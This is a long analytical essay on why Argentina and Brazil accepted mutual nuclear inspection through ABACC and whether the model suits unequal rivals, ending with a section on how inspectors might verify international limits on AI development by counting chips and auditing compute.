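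| | 1980: cooperation agreement | 1985–88: declarations and visits | 1990–91: inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| River dispute settled | Yes, in 1979 | Yes | Yes |
| Shared rejection of the NPT | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Foreign limits on nuclear supplies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regular contact between engineers | Occasional | Yes | Yes, with a common accounting system |
| Enrichment plants publicly known | Neither | Argentina's from 1983, Brazil's from 1987 | Both |
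| Civilian presidents | Neither | Both | Both |
| Brazilian president able to overrule the armed services | Not tested, since a general governed | No | Yes |
| Governments opening the economy | Argentina only | Neither, to any great extent | Both |

Only the ability to overrule Brazil's armed services and the opening of both economies first appear in the last column. Collor brought both to Brazil, so the dates cannot show which mattered more. The Cold War was also ending in 1990, and the engineers had already done most of the groundwork.

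### What the armed services and nuclear commissions had to give up

The Bilateral Agreement left the strongest opponents with most of what they wanted, so Collor and Menem did not have to defeat every opponent.

| Establishment | What inspection threatened | What it kept or gained |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian Navy | The secrecy of its centrifuges and its submarine project | The right to enrich uranium and use nuclear propulsion, and protection for industrial secrets |
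| Brazilian Air Force | Its studies of explosives and the shafts at Cachimbo | Nothing comparable |
| Brazilian Army | Its project for a reactor suited to making plutonium | Nothing comparable, but the project was already short of money |
| Brazil's nuclear commission | Control over who could enter Brazilian plants | A share in running the new system and in choosing inspectors |
| Argentina's nuclear commission, the CNEA | Freedom from inspection at Pilcaniyeu and Ezeiza | The right to enrich and reprocess, a similar share in the new system, and better prospects with foreign suppliers |
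| Argentine armed forces | The distant option of a weapon | Nothing comparable |

The Navy mattered most because it owned the only Brazilian programme that worked. The agreement allowed the enrichment and propulsion work the Navy wanted and banned explosives, which it did not want. The Navy stood to lose secrecy, so it valued the confidentiality rules and having ABACC between its plants and the IAEA. Historians have to infer much of this reasoning from the terms the Navy accepted, because few documents are available.

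The Air Force lost everything it had been preparing, but it could not easily object because the shafts had already embarrassed the government internationally.

Argentina's armed forces had little power to resist inspection after they lost the Falklands War and the junta's leaders went to prison. The CNEA was a more serious obstacle because it had long worked to make Argentina independent in nuclear technology. By 1990, however, it was so short of money that budget cuts threatened it more than inspectors did. Inspections might even help the CNEA, since it hoped to keep exporting research reactors, and foreign customers and suppliers wanted proof that its programme was peaceful.

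The costs were also the same on both sides, which made it easier for each president to defend the agreement at home. Each country gave up the right to "peaceful nuclear explosions", opened an enrichment plant that it had kept secret, and sent its own specialists to inspect the other. The two governments also share ABACC's budget equally, at about $5 million a year in total according to Dunlap. A Brazilian officer who complained about Argentines in his plant could be told that Brazilians were in theirs. (Whether this would have worked if one country had been far ahead is a separate question.)

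### Which conditions look necessary

Brazil and Argentina failed repeatedly to reach an agreement before they succeeded, so their history offers more evidence than a single agreement would. The settlement of the river dispute is the condition most likely to have been necessary, because each government in turn had refused nuclear talks until then. It was probably also necessary that neither country seriously feared invasion by the other. Governments rarely show their most sensitive plants to a country they expect to fight, and the military regimes became more open as that fear faded.

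In Brazil, inspection also seems to have required a president who could overrule the armed forces. Sarney wanted better relations with Argentina but could not deliver inspection. The terms also seem to have needed to be acceptable to the Navy, since even Collor would probably not have tried to close Cachimbo, dismantle the parallel programme and take away the Navy's centrifuges all at once.

The two countries' shared objection to the NPT shaped the agreement and made it easier to win support for. Without that objection, they might have gone straight to the IAEA, as most others did. The engineers' friendships, the presidential visits and the pressure from suppliers all seem to have helped, but none seems to have been decisive. The role of economic opening is the hardest to judge. Argentina wanted mutual checks before it opened its economy, and both countries kept ABACC even as the Kirchner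 governments in Argentina reversed much of Menem's liberalisation after 2003. Opening may still have persuaded Brazil to begin, because it is easier to keep an agency going than to create one.

Cooperation began under two dictatorships, so it did not require democracy, and foreign pressure alone was not enough to produce inspection. But one success cannot show that every condition present at the time was necessary. To separate the effect of Collor's authority over the armed forces from that of his economic policy, a historian would need a similar country whose president had one without the other. Dunlap studied the two programmes from 1945 to 1995 and concluded that their development does not fit most of the models political scientists have used to explain it.

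## Would it have worked between unequal rivals?

In 1990 Argentina and Brazil each had an enrichment plant it had built in secret and then shown to the other. Some writers think this rough equality helped make mutual inspection possible. Carasales (1995), in *The Argentine-Brazilian Nuclear Rapprochement*, argued that because the two civil programmes "had advanced to a roughly similar level", it was the right time to cooperate instead of competing. If equality was essential, the arrangement has little to offer rivals when one is far ahead.

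### The argument from similar capacity

Carasales gave this point a single sentence among many other causes. It works as an argument about safety only if several things were true in 1990. The two countries had to be about equally far from a bomb. A state that broke the agreement had to need a long time to build a weapon, and its neighbour had to learn of the breach early enough to start its own programme and finish at nearly the same time. Cheating would then have brought hardly any advantage. Both governments also had to understand this, so that neither was afraid to stop its own preparations and let inspectors in.

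A simpler version of the argument is about fairness. Both countries gave up much the same things, so each president could defend the agreement at home. This argument does not depend on assumptions about bombs, but it does not show that openness was safe.

### Twelve months against two

Suppose two rivals would each need 12 months to build a weapon, and inspectors discover cheating one month after it begins. If one rival cheats, the other has 11 months after the discovery to protest, seek sanctions or build its own weapon. If it starts building at once, it finishes only a month after the cheat.

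Now suppose one rival needs 12 months and the other only two. The faster one starts on 1 January and has its weapon on 1 March. The slower one still learns of the work on 1 February, but has only one month to respond. If it starts building at once, it finishes 11 months after its rival.

The sums behind these cases are:

warning = cheat's breakout time − detection time

cheat's lead = detection time + rival's breakout time − cheat's breakout time

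| Case | Cheat's breakout time | Rival's breakout time | Warning | Cheat's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 12 months | 12 months | 11 months | 1 month |
| Both fast | 2 months | 2 months | 1 month | 1 month |
| The faster state cheats | 2 months | 12 months | 1 month | 11 months |
| The slower state cheats | 12 months | 2 months | 11 months | None, since the rival could finish 9 months earlier |

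If two rivals could build a weapon equally fast, one that cheated would gain only a short lead, but the other would get much warning only if breakout times were long. Two rivals that could each break out in a month would have only that month to settle a crisis, and each might rush to build a weapon in case the other was doing so. Brazil and Argentina were equally matched in 1990 and both had long breakout times, so their case cannot show which of these conditions mattered more.

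Better inspection does little to help the slower state. Even if inspectors discovered the cheating on the first day, the faster state would still be armed ten months before its rival. The lead shrinks only if the slower state catches up by building the plants that frighten its neighbours, or if the faster one accepts limits on its capacity. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran set such limits, cutting Iran's centrifuges and uranium stock so that breakout would take about a year. The Bilateral Agreement between Brazil and Argentina contains none.

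The example assumes that the slower state can only respond by building its own bomb, but it might have a stronger army or an ally with nuclear weapons. The lead also matters only if the faster state would use it to threaten or attack. If the two states had no dispute serious enough for a nuclear threat, an 11-month lead would be more embarrassing than dangerous for the slower one.

### How equal were they?

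Brazilian officials had a similar worry about warning time. *The Denuclearization of Brazil and Argentina* (Goldemberg, Feu Alvim and Mafra, 2018) reports that the secret Brazilian study of the early 1980s judged Argentina closer to a nuclear device, and that its purpose was to give the government enough notice of an Argentine explosive to decide what to do.

Brazil was still behind Argentina in 1985, when it turned down Argentina's guarantee system. Its foreign minister wanted the chance to catch up, and other officials wanted to study the effect on "relative parity". Brazil accepted inspection in 1990, three years after announcing that it could enrich uranium. This is the best evidence for the equal-capacity argument, because the slower country held back until it had closed much of the gap. But Brazil also had a new president by then. It had the enrichment technology for the last two and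 a half years of President Sarney's term, but he left any formal system to his successor, so parity may have been necessary for Brazil's consent but was not enough.

The two programmes were also less alike than "parity" suggests. Argentina's reactors ran on natural uranium and its unfinished reprocessing plant would have produced plutonium, while Brazil's Navy was enriching uranium with centrifuges. *Rethinking Nuclear Cooperation in Argentina's and Brazil's Competition for Prestige, 1972–1980*, a history based on newly declassified documents, argues that these "fundamental technological differences" gave nuclear officials opportunities to cooperate years before the 1980 agreement. That is plausible, because countries with identical programmes would have had less to teach each other and less to trade.

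Brazil was also the larger country, with more than four times Argentina's population in 1990. Yet Argentina proposed mutual checks and Brazil put them off, and Carasales describes Argentina as often the leader in the process and Brazil as the follower. This history does not fit well with the argument in Aguilar (2013), *Brasil – Argentina e o Sistema Regional de Salvaguardas Nucleares*, that a partner with greater capacity often makes confidence-building faster and more extensive. Aguilar cites Brazil's weight in South America.

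The two countries were therefore equal in a narrow sense. By 1990 each had a working enrichment method, and neither had stockpiled bomb material or had a plant that could make it quickly.

### What inspectors might give away

The equal-capacity argument is about cheating, but inspection is risky even when nobody cheats, because inspectors may learn things that would help their government in a war. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this risk is the main reason states rarely agree to limit their weapons.

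The world spent about 2.2% of its output on its armed forces in 2016. Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals fail to negotiate when they could often reach the same balance of power for less money. Fear of cheating does not fully explain it, since a state could always let in enough inspectors to make cheating obvious. But inspectors who check a military base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

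In their model, one state can arm and the other watches it. The watching state offers a better settlement of their disputes in return for restraint, and withdraws the offer if it discovers cheating. Leaving aside the discounting of future payoffs, the first state will keep its promise if:

(chance that the attempt succeeds or is detected) × (value of the deal) ≥ (chance of success) × (gain from being armed) − (cost of trying)

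Success counts on the left as well as on the right because the model assumes that nobody can hide a finished weapon, so the reward ends whether an attempt succeeds or is detected. Suppose the deal is worth 20 in some unit, the cheat would gain 60 from being armed, and each attempt costs 1. If an attempt has a 5% chance of success, the right side is 0.05 × 60 − 1 = 2, and the chance on the left must be at least 2 ÷ 20, or 10%. Success accounts for half of that, so inspectors must detect about 5% of the attempts that have not yet succeeded. If the chance of success doubles to 10%, the right side rises to 5 and the required detection rate more than triples, to about 17%.

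That sets a minimum for inspection. The trade-off sets a maximum, because the more the watching state learns, the better it would do in a war or an arms race. Beyond some point it would gain more by using the information than by keeping the agreement, and the other state, foreseeing this, will not allow that much inspection. An agreement is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. Coe and Vaynman say in an online appendix that their main results still hold when both sides can arm.

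Inequality matters less here than in the example where one state needs 12 months to build a weapon and the other needs two. Coe and Vaynman show that if openness did not weaken either side militarily, the two could always make a deal, however quickly one of them could arm. Without an agreement, the faster state could still have a weapon in two months, and its rival would probably find out later than if inspectors were present. The agreement therefore leaves the slower state no worse off militarily, and both sides save the cost of arming.

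This reasoning is weaker when both sides are still building. If the slower state would otherwise have spent the next five years catching up, a promise to stop would lock in its disadvantage. Brazil's foreign ministry worried about this in 1985, and the 1991 treaty avoided the problem by letting both countries continue enriching. The model also depends on the watching state rewarding the other's restraint. Between unequal rivals, the slower state would have to give the faster one concessions on territory, trade or something else. Brazil and Argentina took on identical duties and neither compensated the other, which is easier to arrange between equals.

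Coe and Vaynman's clearest case of a severe trade-off is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. To be sure that Saddam Hussein had given up his banned weapons, inspectors needed to enter his palaces and question his Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes. But he lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting a coup. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the inspectors, which American officials took as a sign of guilt.

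Governments can sometimes reduce the trade-off by changing the inspections. In the early 1980s, the United States wanted to inspect Soviet missile sites anywhere and at any time, until it realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles relied on a narrower system. American negotiators had proposed intrusive inspection at one production site, with a sensor that would detect banned missiles leaving the site without revealing the design of permitted ones.

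The trade-off is hard to measure separately from its supposed effect. Coe and Vaynman judge its severity largely from what officials said at the time, and officials who dislike inspection for other reasons can always cite spying. By the mid-1980s, the Soviet leadership had concluded that its generals were resisting inspectors more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country. Iraq is stronger evidence, because the danger to Saddam was real and the inspectors were looking where he was most vulnerable.

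### Why openness cost Brazil and Argentina little

Coe and Vaynman's account of what makes the trade-off mild fits Brazil and Argentina well, though they do not discuss the two countries. They contrast a ban on producing bomb material with a ban on assembling it into weapons. Reactors and enrichment plants are few, large and slow, so inspectors can watch them without going anywhere else. Someone could assemble a weapon quickly at almost any military base, so inspectors would have to visit many bases and would see much else there. ABACC's inspectors follow nuclear material to fuel factories, reactors and laboratories, and have no general right to search barracks or airfields.

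Inspection is also safer for a country where civilian firms run the plants and a free press already reports on the government than for one where soldiers run the plants and the government has to hide its weaknesses from its own people. Between 1980 and 1990, Brazil and Argentina moved some way from the second condition towards the first. Brazilian newspapers, for example, exposed the Cachimbo shafts in 1986. Civilian rule may therefore have helped by making inspection less risky, even though cooperation had begun under the generals.

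The Navy's enrichment centre at Aramar was the main exception, because the armed forces ran it and it was linked to a planned submarine. But an Argentine inspector there would mostly have learned how Brazil's centrifuges worked, which was a commercial and naval secret, rather than how to defeat Brazil in a war. Panels around the centrifuges, confidentiality rules and agreed measuring points could protect that secret. Neither country had a nuclear arsenal for inspectors to find, and the presidential visits had already revealed where the enrichment plants were.

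A joint agency made inspection even easier to accept. Coe and Vaynman suggest that an outside monitor could report only whether a state was complying, provided both sides trusted it to keep everything else secret. According to Carasales, neither country could accept direct inspection by its former rival, but a body made up of both was much easier to accept. ABACC offers weaker protection than a neutral monitor because each country is inspected by citizens of the other. Brazil and Argentina accepted this because neither expected the other to attack. If they had been enemies, the confidentiality rules would not have reassured them.

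### The two Koreas

North and South Korea promised more than Brazil and Argentina did. In a joint declaration of January 1992, they renounced nuclear weapons and agreed to have no enrichment or reprocessing plants and to inspect each other. A joint commission met repeatedly over the following year, but the two sides never agreed on procedures, and neither inspected the other. North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006.

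North and South Korea each had an advantage over the other. South Korea had the larger economy and a growing fleet of power reactors, while North Korea was closer to a bomb because it had a plutonium-producing reactor and was building a reprocessing plant. The South could also rely on its alliance with the United States. On the numbers in the example, the South had the most to fear from being the slower side, yet it pushed for stronger inspections. We would expect this if inspection leaves the slower state better informed and no weaker.

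The negotiators disagreed mainly over access. South Korea wanted to inspect suspicious sites at short notice, including military ones, and North Korea wanted to inspect American bases in the South. The most important places to check were therefore also the ones each side would need in a war, which made the trade-off between verification and military security severe. The two states had also fought a war that ended in only an armistice. Carasales, writing in 1995, thought it highly improbable that states could build nuclear confidence when nearly everything else between them pointed to conflict.

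Korea is poor evidence on whether mutual inspection requires equal rivals, because the hostility between North and South would probably have prevented it between equals too. Outside inspectors still learned something useful there. In 1992 the IAEA found signs that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. That discovery did not stop the programme, but it gave the South a warning that its own agreement with the North had failed to provide.

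### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan provide a better test. They are roughly equal in nuclear arms, which matter most here. Both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and outside estimates put their arsenals at a similar size. Yet neither inspects the other, although a 1988 agreement commits them not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and every January since 1992 they have exchanged lists of the sites the agreement covers.

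The lists reveal little, because most of the sites are large and the other side could find them by satellite. Neither country checks whether the other's list is complete. An inspector inside a site could learn how much bomb material the country had, where it went next and how well it was guarded. Pakistan, which has the smaller army, relies on its nuclear weapons to deter a stronger neighbour and would be especially reluctant to reveal this. Equality has therefore not been enough to bring about inspection where openness is dangerous.

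Dunlap nevertheless suggests that South Asia might suit the ABACC model better than Korea or the Middle East. India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, so neither would be asking the other to accept a lower status. He also counts their nearly 25 years of coexistence as nuclear-armed neighbours as evidence of mutual confidence. That seems generous, since fear of each other's weapons could also explain their restraint. His point about status is stronger. The Americans and the Soviets also had comparable arsenals when they agreed to inspect each other's missile sites in 1987, although they were limiting a class of weapons rather than trying to keep each other from acquiring a first one.

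An arrangement like Brazil and Argentina's would also need a different purpose in South Asia. ABACC's inspections give warning that a state may be about to build a bomb, but India and Pakistan already have bombs. They could still inspect each other to confirm a limit on producing new bomb material, if they agreed on one.

Goldemberg and colleagues report that trade between Brazil and Argentina is six times as large as trade between India and Pakistan, and argue that such ties give neighbours less reason to want a bomb. Causation may also run the other way, because governments allow more trade with neighbours they don't fear.

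### The Middle East

Rivals in the Middle East are plainly unequal. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but most outside experts believe it does, and it has not joined the NPT. Its neighbours have all joined and promised not to have nuclear weapons. Under mutual inspection, Israel would have to either reveal any arsenal it has or exclude the sites its neighbours care about most.

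Openness is also dangerous for the others. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment plants that IAEA inspectors had been visiting. The attackers could locate the plants without the IAEA's help, but Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency soon afterwards. A government that expects air raids has an obvious reason to keep the location of its remaining equipment secret. Coe and Vaynman had made a similar point about the 2015 agreement with Iran. It gave inspectors extensive access to civilian plants but did not let them monitor the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives, because access to those bases could also have helped the United States choose targets.

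Since 2019, a United Nations conference has been trying to prepare a treaty for a Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, without Israel's participation. Its working committee met in New York from 1 to 3 September 2026 to discuss institutions for the future zone. According to ABACC (2026), its officer Christian Elechosa described how Argentina and Brazil built confidence in each other and then began inspections. His audience could use this mainly as a guide to designing institutions, such as how a regional agency might work alongside the IAEA. But that history began with two states that had no nuclear weapons and had not fought each other since the 1820s, and no institution can create those conditions.

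### What ABACC's officials think would travel

The idea that other regions could copy ABACC is common. The Carnegie Endowment (2009), an American research institute, noted that people often consider the approach a model for regions where nuclear weapons might spread. ABACC's own officials are more cautious. In the 2014 interview that Dunlap draws on, Orpet Peixoto of Brazil and Sonia Fernández Moreno of Argentina, who ran ABACC's planning and evaluation, described three conditions for founding the agency:

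- technical alignment, meaning that the two countries had made their systems for accounting and control compatible;
- political and military confidence between the two countries;
- willingness on both sides to accept the stricter demands of an inspection agency.

The list does not include equal capacity. Even technical alignment does not require it, because two countries with very different numbers of centrifuges can account for their nuclear material in the same way. But Peixoto admitted that a similar system would be difficult to build among countries whose mutual confidence or nuclear-weapons status differed from that of Brazil and Argentina. He seems to think the important inequality is between a state that has the bomb and one that does not.

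The last condition, willingness to accept inspection, explains less than the others because it is close to what needs explaining. The list still helps show what the other pairs lack. India and Pakistan could probably align their accounting if they wanted to, but Dunlap sees their lack of will to accept a strict calendar of inspections as the biggest obstacle. The Koreas said in 1992 that they were willing, but they lacked the confidence.

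The two officials disagreed about whether other regions could copy the model. Peixoto thought that parts of it could work even in the Middle East. He expected that within about thirty years the IAEA would have too many plants to inspect, which would give regional agencies more to do. Fernández Moreno was more doubtful, because she thought the way trust had spread from the engineers to the politicians was unique to the two countries. The evidence so far favours her, since nobody has copied the agency in 35 years. Peixoto's more limited claim could still be right, because a region could adopt the accounting rules, or have each country's inspectors check the other's plants, without expecting this to create trust.

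Both agreed that governments find it easier to join a nuclear-weapon-free zone than to accept a rigorous inspectorate. Dunlap counts 114 countries in such zones and two in ABACC. ABACC has technical agreements abroad, including one signed in 2006 with South Korea's nuclear control institute that renews automatically every two years. It covers the accounting and control of nuclear material, safeguards research, and short visits to nuclear sites. North Korea is not involved in it.

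### Brazil's lead since 1991

Brazil and Argentina are no longer equal in enrichment. Brazil has run an industrial centrifuge plant at Resende since 2006, while Argentina's plant at Pilcaniyeu stood idle for many years and has operated only on a small scale since. Carasales already saw the programmes diverging in 1995, when Argentina planned to break up its nuclear commission and had no plans for a nuclear submarine, while Brazil was still working slowly on one.

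The gap may now resemble the example of 12 months against two. Outside estimates in 2005 held that Resende could make enough highly enriched uranium for six bombs a year, or one every two months. Brazil vigorously denied them, and a real breakout would also need a weapon design and would probably start with an obvious rearrangement of the pipes. Argentina has no plant with which it could respond nearly that fast. By the equal-capacity argument, Argentina should be alarmed, but the inspections have continued.

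Equality may therefore have mattered for founding the agency but not for keeping it. Brazil was the slower country in 1985 and had reason to fear that an agreement would make its disadvantage permanent. Once the agency existed, Argentina was the slower side, and the growing gap made inspection more valuable to it because its engineers could see what Brazil's larger plant was doing. By leaving, Argentina would have lost this access and gained nothing. The opportunity to found such an agency may also be brief. According to a summary on New Books Network, a site for interviews with scholars, Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that uncertainty caused by changes of leadership can make arms control possible. Brazil and Argentina had both just changed presidents when they agreed to inspection.

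The leader has less to gain from inspection, a problem that *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) also identifies between AI rivals. If the arrangement came under strain, Brazil would therefore be the more likely source. It has been the more outspoken opponent of the Additional Protocol and has the submarine reactor to protect. But leaving would damage its standing with suppliers, end the legal basis of its agreement with the IAEA, and make its neighbours ask why.

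The table sorts the pairs by relative capacity and by how much inspection would endanger the states that accepted it.

| | Openness costs little security | Openness costs a great deal |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal | Brazil and Argentina in 1990: mutual inspection | India and Pakistan: lists of sites, no inspection |
| Clearly unequal | Brazil and Argentina since Resende: inspection continues | The two Koreas and the Middle East: no mutual inspection |

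In the table, inspection is more closely related to how much the rivals would lose by being open than to how equal they are. But the table has few cases, and the two on the left are the same pair of countries at different times. In the lower of those two, the countries inherited an agency they had founded when they were nearly equal, so it does not show that unequal rivals could have started one.

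The nearest example of unequal rivals accepting nuclear inspection is France and West Germany, which joined Euratom, the European nuclear agency, under a treaty they signed in 1957. West Germany had already promised not to make nuclear weapons, and France tested its first in 1960. Euratom's inspectors have checked civil nuclear material in both countries, but the treaty leaves out material that a member sets aside for defence. France could accept inspection because its weapons plants, which made the two countries unequal, stayed closed. The founders were also allied against the Soviet Union and gave the inspections to a common European body.

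## What would inspectors of AI development count instead of uranium?

ABACC can tell Argentina whether Brazil's declared uranium is still where it should be, because inspectors can weigh uranium. If two rival states agreed to limit AI development, their inspectors would also need something to count.

Developers train an AI model by feeding it huge amounts of data and adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. Both training and inference need compute, the processing capacity of specialised chips, and training a leading model takes many thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Data and algorithms matter too, but *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that chips are easier to control because they are physical objects.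 *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) adds that far fewer companies can make advanced chips than can mine or process uranium.

| Part of nuclear safeguards | Counterpart for AI | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | Advanced AI chips with individual identifiers | The chips exist, but no international register does |
| Declared sites | Declared data centres and chip factories | Proposed |
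| Material balance | A balance of chips, and another of the hours they work | Proposed |
| Seals and cameras | The same equipment in data centres | Available, but no agreement provides for it |
| Short-notice visits | Visits to count chips and check them for tampering | Possible now, but no agreement provides for them |
| Satellite images and trade data | The same, with measurements of power use | Available to governments |
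| Samples of material | Re-running randomly chosen pieces of recorded work | Early pilot |
| Cameras where uranium gas enters and leaves | Taps on a data centre's network links | Early pilot |
| No close counterpart | Chips that report their own location and use | Basic security features exist; versions that could resist a state are proposed |

### A register of chips

Krawec suggests that data-centre operators submit a confidential "hardware inventory report", modelled on the itemised lists that nuclear plants send to the IAEA. The report would list chips, servers, memory, network equipment and cooling systems. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now because no international body has the power to demand it.

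Baker sketches a treaty that would go further. Every advanced AI chip would have a unique identifier, and governments would report the locations of these chips and of the machines that make them. The treaty would allow chips only in factories, data centres, stores and disposal sites, or in transit between them for a limited time. A chip in an unlisted warehouse would then violate the treaty, and inspectors would not have to prove how it had been used.

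At a data centre, inspectors would pick identifiers at random from the register and ask to see those chips. An operator who had diverted some could claim to have shipped them the day before, so Baker suggests requiring operators to keep chips for a minimum period. Operators might also hide undeclared chips by moving them from room to room ahead of the inspectors, so some inspectors would need to watch the exits. Inspectors would want to watch old chips being melted down, or keep them in storage until they were obsolete. At the factories, instruments on the machines would record how many chips were made, and monitors at the gates would look for undeclared shipments.

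Inspectors could start counting AI chips and installing cameras immediately, according to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). This needs no new technology, but a government has to let them in. The number of chips already in circulation would probably be the hardest figure to establish, because companies have sold large numbers without registering them. Ordinary computer chips could be another loophole, and Baker's estimate that inspection would be affordable assumes that nobody could use them for the forbidden work.

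### A chip balance

Suppose a country starts the year with 800,000 registered chips. It receives 300,000 and exports or destroys 100,000, so it should have a million. Inspectors find 990,000:

800,000 + 300,000 − 100,000 − 990,000 = 10,000

One per cent of the chips are unaccounted for. Assume that each can do 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip introduced in 2022. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so assume that they achieve 40% of that speed. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the missing chips could do:

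10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^25 operations

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources used in AI, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. A 1% error in the register could therefore hide a training run of that size. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) uses a rounder figure of 10^25 for the most powerful systems as of 2024. About 3,200 missing chips, a third of 1% of the register, could perform that many operations in 90 days.

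Chips are easier to account for than uranium powder, because inspectors can count them one by one, as ABACC's inspectors count fuel assemblies, instead of relying on imperfect scales. Each chip has a serial number, so inspectors can ask the operator to explain any that are missing. Discrepancies would come from bad paperwork, breakages, theft and resale, and an honest operator could in principle eliminate nearly all of them.

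Missing chips become more dangerous the longer they are missing, because they can keep computing, while a stolen stock of uranium doesn't grow. In a year, 10,000 stolen chips do four times as much work as in 90 days, so a cheat who expected to go undetected for a year would need only about 2,500 chips to do 3 × 10^25 operations. How much error inspectors can tolerate in their count therefore depends on how quickly they would notice the loss.

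The number of chips a cheat would need also shrinks as algorithms improve. The IAEA can keep using 8 kilograms of plutonium as its significant quantity because the physics of a bomb does not change, but AI engineers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with fewer operations. GPT-4 is now far behind the best systems, so rivals negotiating today would presumably set their limit much higher. Suppose they banned training runs above 10^27 operations. A cheat would need about 320,000 chips to exceed that in 90 days, nearly a third of the register, so a 1% error in the count would be harmless. But if better algorithms halved the operations needed each year, then after five years 10,000 chips could produce a model as capable as the one the limit was meant to prevent. The run would also be legal, because it would use only about 3 × 10^25 operations. The governments would have to keep lowering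 the limit, and the inspectors would have to count more and more accurately to enforce it.

Inspectors could feasibly make the chip register more accurate by checking random samples. Cankaya calculates in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, that if 1% of the items are false, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1% are false, inspectors need 3,000 checks for the same chance, whether the register contains a million chips or a hundred million. Baker considered a deliberately extreme case with 2.5 billion chips, in which a violation would need between 10,000 and 100,000 of them. Inspectors would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of detection. By Baker's rough count, the IAEA already checks about 165,000 seals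 and other items a year.

These samples test only registered chips. If a factory makes chips that are never registered, the accounts will still balance, just as they would for a country with a secret enrichment plant. Baker proposes watching the factories and their suppliers, which works only if the countries that have them take part.

### What outsiders can see

A large data centre is hard to hide because it needs a lot of electricity and gives off heat. If each of the 10,000 missing chips used 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, they would use 14 megawatts in total, about as much as 10,000 American homes. Wasil and colleagues suggest that governments could estimate a site's computing capacity from its power supply, much as a Brazilian diplomat once used the power supply to judge Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu. They could also look for heat in infrared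 satellite images, unusual chip imports in customs data and large hardware purchases in financial records.

Wasil and colleagues also list ways to evade these methods. A government could build underground, put the data centre inside a power plant or pump its heat into a lake. It could also make chips domestically or use older ones. They conclude that rough measurements of power may detect only large violations. A factory could also draw the 14 megawatts, or a government could spread that load over ten smaller sites.

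Power readings are even less useful for finding out what a declared data centre is doing. Training and inference can produce different patterns of power use, but Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could disguise them. Brief access to the code might help inspectors, because they could then match known workloads to their power patterns.

### Checking the work

Scher and Thiergart describe a second balance, which they call "compute accounting". The operator logs what its chips do, and inspectors check the log and work out whether the unexplained hours would be enough for a forbidden training run. If the operator of a million chips could not explain 1% of their working time, and could use those hours for a single run, the effect would be the same as 10,000 chips going missing.

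Inspectors need a way to test the log without reading all the operator's data. Cankaya proposes the following procedure, here with a model answering a customer's request:

1. A device on the cable that connects a group of servers to the outside world copies everything that passes. Stock exchanges already use such taps to record their traffic.
2. The tap turns each piece of traffic into a hash, a short code that changes if the data change but does not reveal them. The inspecting side receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
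3. Later, the inspecting side picks some of the hashes at random. The operator must produce data that match them and say which model and settings produced the answer.
4. Computers in a sealed room at the data centre run the same model on the same request and compare the results.
5. The computers report whether the work was what the operator claimed and whether the agreement allowed it.

The operator commits to the record before knowing which parts inspectors will check, so it cannot alter only those parts. In a simple version, the sealed room is used to check which model ran. Cankaya would also let software there, including AI programs, examine what the model was used for, which is much harder to automate reliably.

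An honest rerun might give a different answer because AI chips round their numbers, and the order in which they add them can slightly change the result. Cankaya proposes that the operator record the type of chip, the software versions and how many requests the chips processed together, so that a computer can repeat the additions in the same order. Cankaya has demonstrated this for one small model, but the program is slow.

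A software fault or a cosmic ray that changed one bit could still cause a mismatch. Cankaya expects inspectors to screen millions of pieces of work a day, so even one false alarm in a million would mean several a day. The two sides would need agreed steps for investigating mismatches, as ABACC has for discrepancies in uranium accounts. Cankaya has not worked out what those steps should be.

Engineers have begun to test parts of this. The hardware firm Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running work on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its article *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The article also describes a test site run by the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. The team controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes. Both companies have an interest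 in presenting the field as promising, and the article reports no results. It also says that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support such tools on 28 July 2026.

### Chips that report on themselves

Inspectors would have less to do if the chips produced trustworthy records. A chip could show roughly where it is by answering signals from servers around the world. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves the chip is close to the server. Chips could also keep a log of their work that would show if anyone had altered it.

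A chip signs its replies to location checks with a secret key. According to Scher and Thiergart, the main weakness of these checks is that anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. They suggest adding a secure processor beside each AI chip, in a case that destroys the chip if someone opens it. In 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

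Recent Nvidia chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which hides data while the chip works on it and can prove which program ran. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks it is probably good enough to check commercial AI systems. But its designers did not build it to resist the United States or China, and Harack would not trust it with state secrets.

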